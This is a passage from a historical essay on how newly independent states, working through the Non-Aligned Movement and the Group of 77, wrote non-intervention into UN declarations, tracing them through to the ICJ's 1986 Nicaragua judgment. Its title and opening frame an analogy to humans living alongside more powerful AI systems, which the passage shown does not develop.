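# How weak states defended non-intervention together through the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, and whether humans could do the same among AI systems

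## What did weak states want protected, and what could they use to protect it?

Between 1945 and 1970 the United Nations (UN) grew from 51 member states to 127. Most of the newcomers were former colonies in Africa and Asia. Hardly any of them could have fought off a great power, and few had wealth to bargain with, but each had a vote in the UN General Assembly equal to that of the United States or the Soviet Union. They pooled their votes through the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) and the Group of 77 (G77) to press for rules that would oblige strong states to leave weak ones alone. Historians and lawyers still argue over how far those rules restrained anyone. The same record bears on whether people could protect themselves with a shared rule of this kind if artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to hold more power than humans do.

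### Three terms and a hard case

Intervention means coercive interference, by force or other means, in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself. For example, US Marines occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934, and for most of that time American officials ran the customs houses and controlled the government's spending. Non-intervention is the rule that states must not do this. A government that dislikes its neighbour's election may still condemn the result or recall its ambassador, but it may not arm a militia to reverse it.

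Self-determination is the right of a people to choose its own political status. After 1945 it served mainly as a colony's right to independence. Algerians exercised it in July 1962, when they voted overwhelmingly to leave France, and Algeria joined the UN that October. Because self-determination belongs to peoples while non-intervention protects states, the two can conflict when a people wants to leave a new state. The new governments mostly sided with the state. When Biafra broke away from Nigeria in 1967, only four African governments recognised it.

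Conditional aid is harder to classify. Suppose a poor government asks for a loan, and the lender agrees on condition that it cut food subsidies. Food subsidies are the borrower's business, but nobody owed it the loan, and it can refuse. Whether the condition is coercive depends on the baseline. The government has gained an option if the baseline is having no loan, but refusal brings a penalty if the baseline is already living on the lender's money, with grain imports to pay for next month. Weak states tended to argue from the second baseline. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court, took a position closer to the first in 1986, when it declined to treat an American aid cut-off and trade embargo against Nicaragua as a breach of non-intervention.

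### An order with two classes of state

European powers had long recognised one another as sovereign, though they often violated each other's sovereignty. They mostly denied that the same principle applied outside Europe. Nineteenth-century lawyers explained the difference by a "standard of civilisation", under which a country counted as a full member of the society of states only if Europeans judged that it had an effective government, courts that protected foreigners and their property, and regular diplomacy. The Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage, and reserved full recognition for the civilised.

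Because of this test, China, Siam and Japan had to sign treaties that exempted Europeans from local courts. Japan rewrote its legal codes to end the exemption and succeeded in 1899, but China's lasted until 1943. In Africa the European powers rarely offered even this much. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85 they agreed on how to claim African coastline without any African government present. The powers that set the test also judged who passed, and they gained territory when a state failed.

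According to an E-International Relations essay on sovereignty from 1955 to 2015, only great powers could count on non-interference before 1955. The founding of the UN did not change this at once. Only twelve of the fifty states at the 1945 San Francisco conference were African or Asian. Jan Smuts, the South African statesman who played a large part in the negotiations, saw no conflict between the UN and white imperial rule. The founding documents also kept some of the old vocabulary. The statute of the International Court of Justice still lists principles recognised by "civilized nations" among the sources of law.

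The new states first wanted to be admitted on equal terms, without having to prove that they qualified. The political scientist Robert Jackson later argued that many of them existed because other states recognised them, not because they could defend themselves. A rule that made sovereignty depend on good government or military strength was a constant threat to such states.

### What Latin America had already tried

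Recognition alone had not protected the Latin American republics. Most had been independent since the 1820s and held full legal standing, but European states and the United States still sent warships against them, usually over money. A foreign merchant or bondholder would claim that a Latin American government had cheated him, and his own government would take up the claim and send gunboats.

In 1868 the Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo argued that foreigners were entitled to the same treatment as citizens and no better. They should take their disputes to the local courts, and their home governments should not enforce private claims by diplomatic pressure or force. Latin American governments wrote the idea into constitutions and contracts. The capital-exporting countries never accepted it, arguing that local courts might be corrupt or controlled by the government that had defaulted. That was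 sometimes true, which is partly why the dispute lasted a century.

Luis María Drago, Argentina's foreign minister, made a narrower claim in December 1902, while Britain, Germany and Italy were blockading Venezuela over unpaid debts. He wrote to Washington that a public debt could not justify armed intervention or the occupation of territory in the Americas. A Hague convention of 1907 adopted a weaker version, under which states would not use force to recover contract debts unless the debtor refused arbitration or ignored the award. But the Venezuelan blockade had already led President Theodore Roosevelt to announce in 1904 that the United States might have to police the debtors itself if European creditors were to stay out.

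A convention on the rights and duties of states, signed at Montevideo in 1933, set out the general rule. Under Article 8, no state has the right to intervene in "the internal or external affairs of another". The United States signed with a reservation, but in 1936 it accepted a protocol to the same effect without one. The Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS), signed by the American republics at Bogotá in 1948, went further. It banned intervention "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever", and a separate article banned economic and political coercion meant to force the will of another state.

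On paper, the 1948 treaty gave the weaker republics almost everything they had asked for, and it covers a good part of the conditional-aid problem. Six years later, the United States organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected government. But the treaty's wording survived and gave the Asian and African states a tested text to start from. E-International Relations credits the 1955 Asian-African conference at Bandung, Indonesia, with spreading non-interference worldwide. That seems right, though it seems too generous to credit Bandung with inventing the rule. The Bandung communiqué called for "abstention from intervention or interference in the internal affairs of another country", but Latin American diplomats had already secured stronger language in the binding 1948 treaty.

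### The gap in the UN Charter

The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave weak states considerable legal support. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members" and sets no standard of civilisation for them to meet. Article 2(4) bars members from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 1(2) includes self-determination in the UN's purposes, but as a principle on which to develop friendly relations, and it sets no timetable for ending colonial rule.

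Article 2(7) of the UN Charter restrains only the UN itself. It provides that nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", apart from enforcement measures by the Security Council. A state that funds a coup in a neighbouring country therefore does not break Article 2(7). Many lawyers derive a duty of non-intervention between states from sovereign equality, but nobody spelled it out in 1945. The Charter covered force between states and intervention by the UN, but it did not explicitly cover subversion, economic pressure or propaganda by one state against another, which is where weak states felt most exposed. More than half the governments at Bandung did not yet belong to the UN, and E-International Relations reports a feeling among the participants that the Charter's drafters had neglected non-interference.

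Governments that the new states opposed also invoked Article 2(7). South Africa claimed domestic jurisdiction when the General Assembly discussed its racial laws, and France did the same over Algeria. The claim seldom ended a debate. *The General Assembly*, a reference article on the UN, notes that the Assembly itself decides whether a matter is domestic and often overrides the objecting member by majority vote. The new states saw no inconsistency in demanding non-intervention for themselves while rejecting a colonial power's claim to it, because they never considered a colony a domestic matter.

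### The Assembly and the Security Council

The Charter gives real enforcement power to the Security Council. The Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists, order sanctions and authorise military action, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. The five permanent members are China, France, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States, and any of them can block a substantive decision by voting against it.

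In the General Assembly, every member has one vote and nobody has a veto, but on most subjects the Assembly can only recommend. It must refer to the Security Council any question of peace and security that calls for action, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks. Its binding decisions are mostly on internal matters, such as approving the budget, dividing the cost among the members and electing the Council's non-permanent members. Important questions need two thirds of the members present and voting, and others need a simple majority. Article 13 also gives the Assembly the softer power of encouraging "the progressive development of international law", which became important when the new majority relied on it to draft declarations against intervention.

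South Africa's case in 1974 shows how the powers of the Security Council and the General Assembly interacted. Four states asked the Council to recommend expelling South Africa from the UN, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed the proposal. The Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, then ruled that the South African delegation could not take part in the Assembly's work, and members upheld his ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions. South Africa remained a UN member but was excluded from the Assembly's work until 1994. This account comes from *Membership*, a companion reference article.

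### Counting votes

President Lyndon Johnson, who wanted the US Senate to approve a larger Security Council, put the change in the Assembly into two figures in April 1965. African and Asian states had been 13 members out of 51 in 1945, and were now 61 out of 114. His message is in the record of the hearing, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965). The same geographical count, applied to the admissions listed in *Membership*, gives these totals:

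| End of year | All members | Africa and Asia | Latin America and the Caribbean | Share of the three regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 | 13 | 20 | 65% |
| 1960 | 99 | 49 | 20 | 70% |
| 1961 | 104 | 54 | 20 | 71% |
| 1970 | 127 | 71 | 24 | 75% |

By Johnson's count, African and Asian states ended 1960 one vote short of a majority in the UN General Assembly, which they gained in the autumn of 1961. Together with Latin America, they reached two thirds in 1960, when seventeen states joined the UN, sixteen of them African. But this count includes South Africa, Israel, Japan and Turkey. Without those four, African and Asian states reached a majority in 1963, and two thirds with Latin America in 1961.

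The three regions could use their numbers as a majority only when their governments agreed on what to vote for. In 1945 (the first row of the table), they were already within one vote of two thirds, but this did them little good because most Latin American governments voted with Washington.

The votes were a valuable resource because they came with independence and were very hard to take away. Until 1955 the great powers held up many applications for UN membership in the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto a candidate. A compromise that December let in sixteen states at once. After that, most former colonies joined soon after independence, usually without a dissenting vote.

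Secretary of State Dean Rusk observed in January 1964 that states with 10 per cent of the UN members' population, paying 5 per cent of the regular budget, could in theory form a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. His department considered weighted voting, but Richard Gardner, a deputy assistant secretary of state, explained why it would not work in a speech that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed. Changing the weight of votes meant amending the Charter, which required the consent of two thirds of the members, so the states that stood to lose would have to agree. Any formula they might accept would also have to count population, of which the United States had 6 per cent. Gardner reassured his audience that American influence had never rested on its single vote, since the United States paid the largest share of the UN's bills and other governments often listened to it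 before they voted.

The same amendment rule also limited what the majority could do. In December 1963 the Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen and to reserve five of the ten elected seats for Africa and Asia. The amendment could take effect only if all five permanent members ratified it, and it left their vetoes as they were.

### The Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77

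NAM held its first summit in Belgrade in September 1961, with 25 full participants. Its best-known founders were Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia, Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt, Jawaharlal Nehru of India, Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Sukarno of Indonesia. NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* lists the membership criteria, which a preparatory meeting in Cairo had set that June. A member should follow an independent policy and support movements for national independence. It should not join multilateral alliances or host foreign bases that arose from great-power conflicts. These criteria reflected Nehru's argument at Bandung that a weak state gives up part of what non-intervention protects when it joins a great power's pact. Pakistan, a member of one such pact, disagreed.

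The Non-Aligned Movement has no constitution or permanent secretariat. The chair passes from one summit host to the next, and members decide by consensus, which in practice means substantial agreement rather than unanimity. NTI lists 121 members. Members elected to the Security Council meet there as a caucus and try to take a common position.

The G77 formed on 15 June 1964, at the close of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva, when seventy-seven developing countries signed a joint declaration calling their unity "an indispensable instrument" for changing the world economy. By its own account, the group now has 134 members, and its chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Membership depended on poverty rather than neutrality, so the group could include Pakistan, the Philippines and Brazil, all American allies.

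That difference explains most of the division of labour. NAM dealt with colonies, wars, alliances and disarmament, where a member's ties to Washington or Moscow mattered. The G77 dealt with trade, aid and debt, where those ties mattered less. Their memberships overlap heavily, and a joint committee in New York has coordinated them since 1994. The division still roughly holds. allAfrica's *Rwanda*, an October 2026 opinion piece on the country's coming year in the G77 chair, places the group's strength in development, debt, trade and climate finance, and notes that its chair does not decide questions of war and peace. But the G77 has never treated non-intervention as outside its remit. The Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), which its foreign ministers adopted in New York on 25 September, reaffirms non-interference and self-determination in its second paragraph, before it turns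 to the world economy.

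## How did the new majority write non-intervention into UN declarations?

The Latin American treaties contained most of the wording weak states wanted, but bound only the American republics. African and Asian governments needed a text that applied to every UN member and covered the pressures the Charter had left out. In 1970 they got one that the great powers accepted as a statement of law. When they asked for much more in a 1981 declaration, most Western states voted against it.

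### From a trade treaty to the Cairo summit

In April 1954 India and China signed an agreement on trade and pilgrimage between India and Tibet. Its preamble listed what became known as the Five Principles: respect for each other's territorial integrity and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. India wanted China, which had the larger army, to promise restraint. China wanted India to accept that Tibet was Chinese, and neither government consulted the Tibetans. The agreement lapsed in June 1962, and the two countries fought a border war that October.

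Governments kept citing the Five Principles anyway. In 1957 the General Assembly put most of them into a resolution on neighbourly relations, which India, Sweden and Yugoslavia had proposed.

The twenty-nine governments at Bandung in April 1955 had already expanded the five principles to ten. Besides the clause on non-interference, they asked states not to put pressure on other countries and not to use defence pacts to serve the interests of a great power. In return, Pakistan, Turkey and other American allies got a clause recognising each nation's right to defend itself "singly or collectively". The delegates argued more over colonialism. John Kotelawala, the prime minister of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), asked why they condemned Western empires but not Soviet control of Eastern Europe. They settled on condemning colonialism "in all its manifestations", which let each government decide whether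 the phrase covered Soviet control of countries such as Poland. Variants of the phrase reappeared in UN texts over the next decade.

In September 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked the Assembly for a declaration against colonialism. African and Asian members supported the idea but wrote their own text, in language that Western governments would find harder to reject. The Assembly adopted it on 14 December as resolution 1514, by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained: Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

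Resolution 1514 declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination. It rejected the old standard of civilisation by ruling out a lack of political, economic or educational preparation as a pretext for delaying independence. It also protected the new states' borders by treating attempts to break up a country's territory as incompatible with the UN Charter. Its last paragraph called for non-interference in the internal affairs of all states but did not define interference.

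NAM addressed this gap at its 1961 Belgrade summit, where members described any attempt to impose a social or political system on a people by force from outside as a direct threat to world peace. In Cairo in October 1964, forty-seven governments asked the General Assembly to adopt a declaration on the principles of peaceful coexistence to mark the UN's twentieth anniversary the following year.

Western governments regarded "peaceful coexistence" as a Soviet slogan. The UN body already studying the subject had a more neutral name, the Special Committee on Friendly Relations. It had just met in Mexico City and failed to agree on non-intervention.

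### Three drafts in the First Committee

The Soviet Union began the process in 1965 by asking the General Assembly for an urgent agenda item on "the inadmissibility of intervention". American troops had landed in the Dominican Republic that April, and American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam. The item went to the First Committee, where all members of the Assembly discuss political and security questions.

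The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1395th Meeting* (1965) records that the Soviet delegate, Nikolai Fedorenko, opened the debate on 3 December with a long attack on the United States. He cited the American envoy Averell Harriman's remark that non-intervention was becoming obsolete, and a House of Representatives resolution defending armed intervention against subversion in Latin America. He also counted some American aid as intervention, because Congress required recipients to encourage private investors and give up the right to nationalise foreign property. Costa Rica had suggested sending the question to a special committee, since Latin America had needed a century to win acceptance for the rule. Fedorenko treated this as a delaying tactic and pointed out that the Assembly had adopted resolution 1514 very quickly.

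The United Arab Republic (Egypt) answered with a draft based on the Cairo programme, which twenty-six non-aligned delegations came to sponsor. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1403rd Meeting* (1965), the Egyptian delegate described non-intervention as a duty for great powers and "a right and an immunity" for small ones. He considered non-intervention inseparable from self-determination. On that view, a colonial power that sent troops against an independence movement was intervening, even if it called the colony its own territory. He also wanted the declaration to cover economic pressure.

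The Latin American governments presented a draft of their own, with eighteen or nineteen sponsors (the records give both figures). They wanted subversion to be treated the same as invasion, largely because of Cuba, which the OAS had condemned the year before for trying to overthrow the Venezuelan government. El Salvador's delegate traced the non-intervention rule to a proposal his country had made in 1928. He also regretted that members were using the debate to accuse one another, since, he said, no country was guiltless.

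Western delegations also wanted the text to cover subversion. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador, argued that arming guerrillas to overthrow a newly independent government was intervention, even if the sponsor called it a war of national liberation. Belgium asked for recognition of every government's right to call in foreign help without having to justify it. Earlier at the same meeting, Bulgaria had argued that South Vietnam's request for help justified nothing, because the United States had installed the government that made it. Jamaica also saw a problem with such requests. It accepted that help a government had asked for was lawful, but said somebody had to decide whether the people asking were entitled to speak for the country. None of the drafts provided a way to decide this.

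Delegates alleged more kinds of intervention as the debate went on. Most were criticising a particular state, which was rarely an ally. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1405th Meeting* (1965), Jordan's delegate counted the pressure that some states put on others over UN votes as intervention. Sudan objected to foreign military bases and to aid with conditions that gave donors control over African economies. Bulgaria and Mongolia objected to the Hallstein doctrine, West Germany's policy of punishing countries that recognised East Germany.

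Indonesia had been sending armed raiders into Malaysia for more than two years, and Malaysia's delegate doubted that a resolution would make states give up practices they had profited from. He also told the committee that "intervention" could not be defined.

### How the drafts became one

Three competing drafts could have produced a narrow vote along Cold War lines, or no declaration. The non-aligned and Latin American groups also needed each other's votes for a two-thirds majority. Burma's delegate told the committee that he could support all three drafts and asked their sponsors to write a single text.

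The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1406th Meeting* (1965) records that on 10 December Jamil Baroody of Saudi Arabia argued that the Latin American and Afro-Asian texts were close enough to merge. He wanted the Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom to help with a joint text and then withdraw their own proposals. He also wanted to replace the word "neo-colonialism", which he found ambiguous, with a phrase about colonialism in its old and new forms. The final text refers to "colonialism in all its forms and manifestations", wording similar to Bandung's.

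Jamaica's delegate pointed out that the delegations that wanted a solemn declaration were unwilling to spend time drafting it, while those willing to take their time wanted only an ordinary resolution. He would have given the drafting several months, but the committee gave it about a week.

According to the committee's account in the UN General Assembly's *1408th Plenary Meeting* (1965), the committee heard sixty-four speakers and held fifteen meetings. An informal working group then negotiated for several days with the sponsors of the drafts and amendments and produced a single text, which fifty-seven delegations sponsored. The UN's catalogue entry, *The inadmissibility of intervention* (UN General Assembly, 1965), lists forty-six sponsors, none of them a member of NATO or the Warsaw Pact. Each superpower therefore had to decide whether to oppose a text from much of Africa, Asia and Latin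 America.

To produce the text, the working group left out a good deal. The text names no offender, which Cuba called its chief shortcoming. It does not mention military bases, despite complaints from Sudan and Mongolia. Pakistan regretted that the text did not condemn the expulsion of peoples from their homelands. The text also does not define intervention.

### What resolution 2131 forbids beyond armed force

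The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention in the Domestic Affairs of States* (resolution 2131, 1965) repeats the OAS Charter's ban on intervention in another state's internal or external affairs almost word for word in its first operative paragraph. That paragraph also condemns armed intervention and all other interference or attempted threats against "the personality of the State" or its political, economic and cultural elements. Malaysia's delegate objected that the UN Charter did not use the word "personality" in this way, and that he could not see what would count as intervention in external affairs. A plausible example would be a threat to stop buying a country's exports unless it left the Non-Aligned Movement.

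Paragraph 2 covers most of what weak states feared apart from invasion. Its first sentence bars states from using economic, political or other measures to coerce another state, either to subordinate "the exercise of its sovereign rights" or to secure "advantages of any kind". Its second sentence bars them from organising, financing, inciting or tolerating subversive, terrorist or armed activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another state's regime, and from interfering in another state's civil strife. Because the ban includes toleration, a government can break it by ignoring an exile group's training camp.

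Paragraph 2 leaves unclear whether a lender may insist on a cut in food subsidies. The lender breaks the rule only if it "coerces" the borrower, and the resolution gives no test for coercion. Sudan could therefore read the clause as a ban on conditional aid, while a donor could conclude that it may still set terms.

The remaining paragraphs are meant mainly to keep non-intervention from being used against colonised peoples. Paragraph 5 gives every state an inalienable right to choose its political, economic, social and cultural systems. On its own, that right would have supported South Africa's defence of its racial laws, so paragraph 6 requires states to respect self-determination and to help eliminate colonialism and racial discrimination. Under paragraph 3, using force to deprive a people of its national identity violates non-intervention. Paragraph 7 extends the word "State" to groups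 of states, and paragraph 8 leaves the Charter's provisions on peace and security unchanged.

### A nearly unanimous vote

The First Committee approved the merged draft on 20 December by 100 votes to none, with a few abstentions. The next evening the plenary Assembly adopted it by 109 votes to none, with only the United Kingdom abstaining. Malta did not vote. Its delegate, Arvid Pardo, explained that several states that had supported the draft in committee were openly violating it and were unlikely to change their policies.

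Explaining the United States' vote in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1423rd Meeting* (1965), Charles Yost had already described the text as "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". He argued that formulating the law was the job of the Special Committee on Friendly Relations. Japan and Israel took similar positions. Belgium had abstained in the committee because of the hasty drafting and the lack of preparatory work by experts. The Netherlands had also abstained there but voted for the text in the plenary, on the understanding that it neither added to nor reduced anyone's obligations under the Charter.

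Even the declaration's enthusiastic supporters disagreed about what it meant. Fedorenko read it as condemning the United States in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. Goldberg replied that paragraph 2 described what North Vietnam was doing to South Vietnam, and that nothing like it had appeared in the original Soviet draft. Brazil argued that paragraph 8 left the OAS free to act collectively against subversion. Brazil had a direct interest in that reading because a Brazilian general was commanding the OAS force in the Dominican Republic. Jamaica had argued during the debate that a regional organisation could intervene only in collective self-defence or with the UN's approval.

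Cyprus concluded that no treaty could give one state a right to intervene in another. It had in mind the treaty it signed at independence, under which Britain, Greece and Turkey could act to preserve its constitutional settlement. Pakistan insisted that a state could not seize territory and then use the declaration to avoid criticism, and Afghanistan insisted that the declaration did not affect peoples in disputed territories who were demanding self-determination. Neither named a place, but Pakistan was almost certainly thinking of Kashmir, which it disputed with India, and Afghanistan of the Pashtun areas of Pakistan.

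The vote of 109 to none therefore overstates how much the members agreed on. But governments accepted the rule enough to argue that they had not broken it. None claimed a general right to intervene. They accused someone else, or described their own conduct as self-defence or as help that a government had asked for. Guatemala's delegate even told the committee that the overthrow of his country's government in 1954 had been a purely domestic affair, and that the rebels had got their weapons from foreign sympathisers because Guatemala had no arms factories.

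A year later, the Soviet foreign minister asked for a new agenda item on whether states were observing resolution 2131, according to the UN General Assembly's *Status of the Implementation of the Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention* (1966). Nineteen Latin American countries amended the Soviet draft to condemn indirect intervention as well. They were reacting to the Tricontinental Conference, a meeting of revolutionary movements and governments in Havana that January, which Bolivia called the first international violation of the declaration. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1480th Meeting* (1966), Tanzania complained that the quarrel over the conference was distracting members from Vietnam, and Belgium warned that reaffirming a principle too often might weaken it. Cyprus described the declaration as political in origin "but legal in scope and effect", which the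 United States had denied.

### The Special Committee and the question of consensus

The Assembly had created the Special Committee in 1963, with twenty-seven members, to draw up legal principles, including non-intervention. In December 1965 it added Algeria, Chile, Kenya and Syria. African, Asian and Latin American states, together with Yugoslavia, then held eighteen of the thirty-one seats.

The members disagreed about how the committee should decide, and both sides had a point. Western governments argued for consensus, because a state that lost a vote could deny that the text described the law. Many developing countries suspected that consensus would let each great power veto the rules meant to restrain it, and they pointed out that the Assembly's rules of procedure allowed majority decisions.

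In March 1966 the majority on the committee voted, 22 to 8 with 1 abstention, to abide by resolution 2131 on non-intervention and to consider additional proposals only to widen the area of agreement. Western members protested that the committee was turning a hurried political declaration into its legal text. But all of them except the United Kingdom had voted for that declaration in the plenary three months earlier, which weakened their protest.

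After the vote, Western members still wanted the text to recognise that states may legitimately try to influence one another, and the majority would not reopen Resolution 2131. The committee went back to seeking general agreement, but the two sides remained deadlocked until 1970, when the UN's twenty-fifth anniversary gave them a deadline. At Geneva that spring, Western governments accepted the language of 2131 with small changes, as part of a package of seven principles. The United Kingdom recorded its view that states in an interdependent world would inevitably try to influence one another's policies, and that the law did not forbid this as long as they respected one another's sovereign equality.

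The Assembly adopted the package without a vote on 24 October 1970, as resolution 2625. This table compares its treatment of non-intervention with the earlier text:

| Subject | Resolution 2131 (1965) | Resolution 2625 (1970) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not intervene | "No State", with groups of states covered in a later paragraph | "No State or group of States" |
| Armed intervention and other interference | "are condemned" | "are in violation of international law" |
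| Purpose of economic or political coercion | To subordinate sovereign rights "or" secure advantages | To subordinate sovereign rights "and" secure advantages |
| Subversion and civil strife | Ban on organising, financing, inciting or tolerating violent overthrow | Same ban, with further rules on armed bands under the principle on force |
| Depriving peoples of national identity by force | Violates their rights and non-intervention | Same wording |
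| Observance as a condition of peace | Operative paragraph | Moved to the preamble |
| Choice of political and economic system | Inalienable right of every state | Same wording |
| Self-determination | One short paragraph, which also covers colonialism and racial discrimination | A separate and much longer principle |
| UN Charter | Leaves its peace and security provisions unaffected and names three chapters | Similar clause without the chapter numbers |

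The most important change is from "are condemned" to "are in violation of international law". In 1965 the United States voted for almost identical wording but denied that it stated the law. In 1970 the United States joined a consensus on a text that classified the same conduct as unlawful.

Weak states may have conceded some protection when "or" became "and". Suppose a large importer threatens to stop buying a country's sugar unless that country awards a mining contract to one of the importer's companies. Under the 1965 wording, coercion to secure the contract is enough to break the rule. Under the 1970 wording, the importer's lawyers could argue that the coercion must also have subordinated the exercise of the country's sovereign rights. The OAS Charter had also used "and", so the change may have been more a return to the older formula than a concession. Resolution 2625, the 1970 text, does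 not define coercion.

Resolution 2625 has a longer passage on self-determination than 2131 and deals more carefully with the conflict between peoples and states. Under it, a colony has a status separate from the state that administers it, and a people forcibly denied self-determination may seek and receive support for its resistance in accordance with the Charter. The members left open whether that support could include weapons. The new states got a clause against breaking up existing countries, but it protects only states that respect self-determination and have a government representing the whole people "without distinction as to race, creed or colour". Most governments understood that South Africa failed that condition. Some lawyers later inferred from the clause a wider right of oppressed peoples to secede, which few of the governments that negotiated it would have accepted.

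### The longer declaration of 1981

Resolution 2625 left the older complaints about foreign bases and hostile propaganda largely unresolved. In December 1978 eighteen states, among them India, Cuba, Guyana and Yugoslavia, sponsored a new draft, the UN General Assembly's *Non-interference in the internal affairs of States* (1978). The UN General Assembly's *Review of the Implementation of the Declaration* (1981) shows that by 1981 the First Committee was handling the subject in its yearly discussion of international security. On 9 December 1981 the Assembly adopted a full Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention and Interference, resolution 36/103, by 120 votes to 22, with 6 abstentions.

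Resolution 2625 sets out non-intervention in five short paragraphs, while Resolution 36/103 has more than twenty clauses of rights and duties. Under Resolution 36/103, states must not strengthen military alliances or set up bases as part of great-power confrontation, and they must stop transnational companies from serving as instruments of political pressure. They must refrain from hostile propaganda, combat "false or distorted news", and not exploit or distort human rights issues as a means of interference. But peoples under colonial rule, foreign occupation or racist regimes may wage armed struggle, and states have a duty to support their right to self-determination.

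The title now also referred to "intervention and interference", which could cover conduct that coerced nobody. A government that publicly condemned its neighbour's election would not be intervening in the ordinary sense, but the neighbour could now call the statement a defamatory campaign. Western governments had reason to object, because the declaration threatened their alliances, their press and their criticism of other governments' human rights records. The Soviet Union voted for the declaration, although it had invaded Afghanistan two years earlier.

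In 1965 the majority could have passed a declaration as specific as the 1981 one if the non-aligned and Latin American groups had agreed on it. They chose vaguer wording, which won the votes of the United States and the Soviet Union because each could use it to accuse the other without admitting any wrongdoing of its own. The 1981 declaration spelled out more of the majority's complaints and lost the support of many of the governments those complaints were about.

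A supporter of the 1981 text could reply that aid conditions, foreign bases and corporate pressure were what weak states actually faced, and that a rule strong states could comfortably sign would not restrict them. That is a fair criticism of resolutions 2131 and 2625. But most of the 120 states that voted for the 1981 text had no bases abroad and little trade to withhold, so a ban on foreign bases or economic reprisals would barely restrict them. The 22 opponents included the United States and many of its principal allies, which had the bases, the aid budgets and the companies.

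## How can a vote by weak states bind strong ones?

On most subjects the General Assembly can only recommend, so the 109 votes for resolution 2131 did not bind any government. Yet in June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a legal duty of non-intervention, and it used resolutions 2131 and 2625 as part of its evidence that the duty existed. A recommendation can help establish such a duty through customary international law, which binds states because they follow a practice and accept it as legally required.

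### Practice and belief

The Court's statute describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". A judge therefore has to find both practice and opinio juris. Practice is what governments do, including what they protest against and what they let pass. Opinio juris is their belief that the law requires the practice. For example, governments usually receive a visiting president with a guard of honour, and they do not arrest him. Both habits are very regular, but governments believe the law requires only the second, so a host that omits the guard of honour is rude but breaks no law.

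Non-intervention is hard to prove from how states behave, because complying with it mostly means doing nothing. Uruguay has never overthrown the government of Chad, but that may show respect for the law or only a lack of motive and means. Judges therefore pay close attention to what governments say about such a rule, and nearly all governments state their views on the record in the General Assembly.

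Suppose the Assembly declares that international law forbids states to poison shared rivers. The resolution itself is not binding, but each government that votes for it publicly states what it believes the law is, and a court may count that as opinio juris. The court then checks whether states' conduct matches that belief. It does if states mostly refrain from poisoning shared rivers and protest when one of them does it, and if the accused government denies the poisoning or says it was an accident. The rule is then customary law, and it binds even states that voted against the resolution or joined the UN later. It does not bind a persistent objector, a state that openly and consistently opposed the rule while it was forming.

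The wording of a resolution also matters. The Institute of International Law (1987), an association of international lawyers, distinguished resolutions that state existing law from those that help to develop new law, and noted that one text may do both. Resolution 2625 states law when it classifies armed intervention as a violation of international law, but its call for states to cooperate in promoting economic growth is closer to policy.

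A vote is weak evidence on its own. A delegation may support a text to please an ally, or because opposing it would look bad and supporting it has no downside. Delegations may also deny that they are voting on law at all, as the United States did in 1965. The most informative votes come from states the rule would restrain, because they have a reason to refuse. According to its *Summary of the Judgment of 27 June 1986* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated factual evidence in a similar way, giving particular weight to official statements that admitted facts unfavourable to the speaker's own government.

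### The contra war reaches the Court

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing guerrilla movement, led the overthrow of Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza. By January 1981 the United States had given the new government more than $100 million in aid. It then stopped the aid, saying that Nicaragua was supplying weapons to guerrillas in El Salvador. Later that year it began supporting the contras, armed opponents of the Sandinistas who included former members of Somoza's National Guard.

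The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) records that the US Congress voted money in 1983 for intelligence agencies to support military operations in Nicaragua. Early in 1984, people paid by an American agency laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports without warning ships, and American agents helped plan attacks on oil installations and a naval base. The judges found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one of the two main contra forces, but did not accept that it had created that force or devised all its strategy.

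Nicaragua sued in April 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point in November, and announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part. Under the Court's rules, Nicaragua still had to prove its case, but no American lawyer cross-examined its witnesses. Judge Robert Jennings of the United Kingdom called the American absence unfortunate, perhaps not least for the United States.

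An American reservation then made the Assembly's declarations much more important. When the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, it excluded disputes arising under a multilateral treaty unless every treaty party affected by the decision was also before the Court. A ruling would affect El Salvador, which was not a party to the case, so the judges voted 11 to 4 to rule out claims under the UN and OAS Charters. Nicaragua could therefore not rely on the OAS Charter's ban on intervention, the strongest that Latin America had obtained. But the reservation covered only treaties, so the judges could still apply customary international law, and they used the Assembly's declarations as part of the evidence for it.

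### How the judges used resolutions 2131 and 2625

The two governments largely agreed on what the law was, but the International Court of Justice did not think this was enough to establish it. Two states can bind themselves by treaty, but they cannot make a rule customary law just by agreeing that it is. The judges had to find that states in general accepted the rule as law and that their practice confirmed it.

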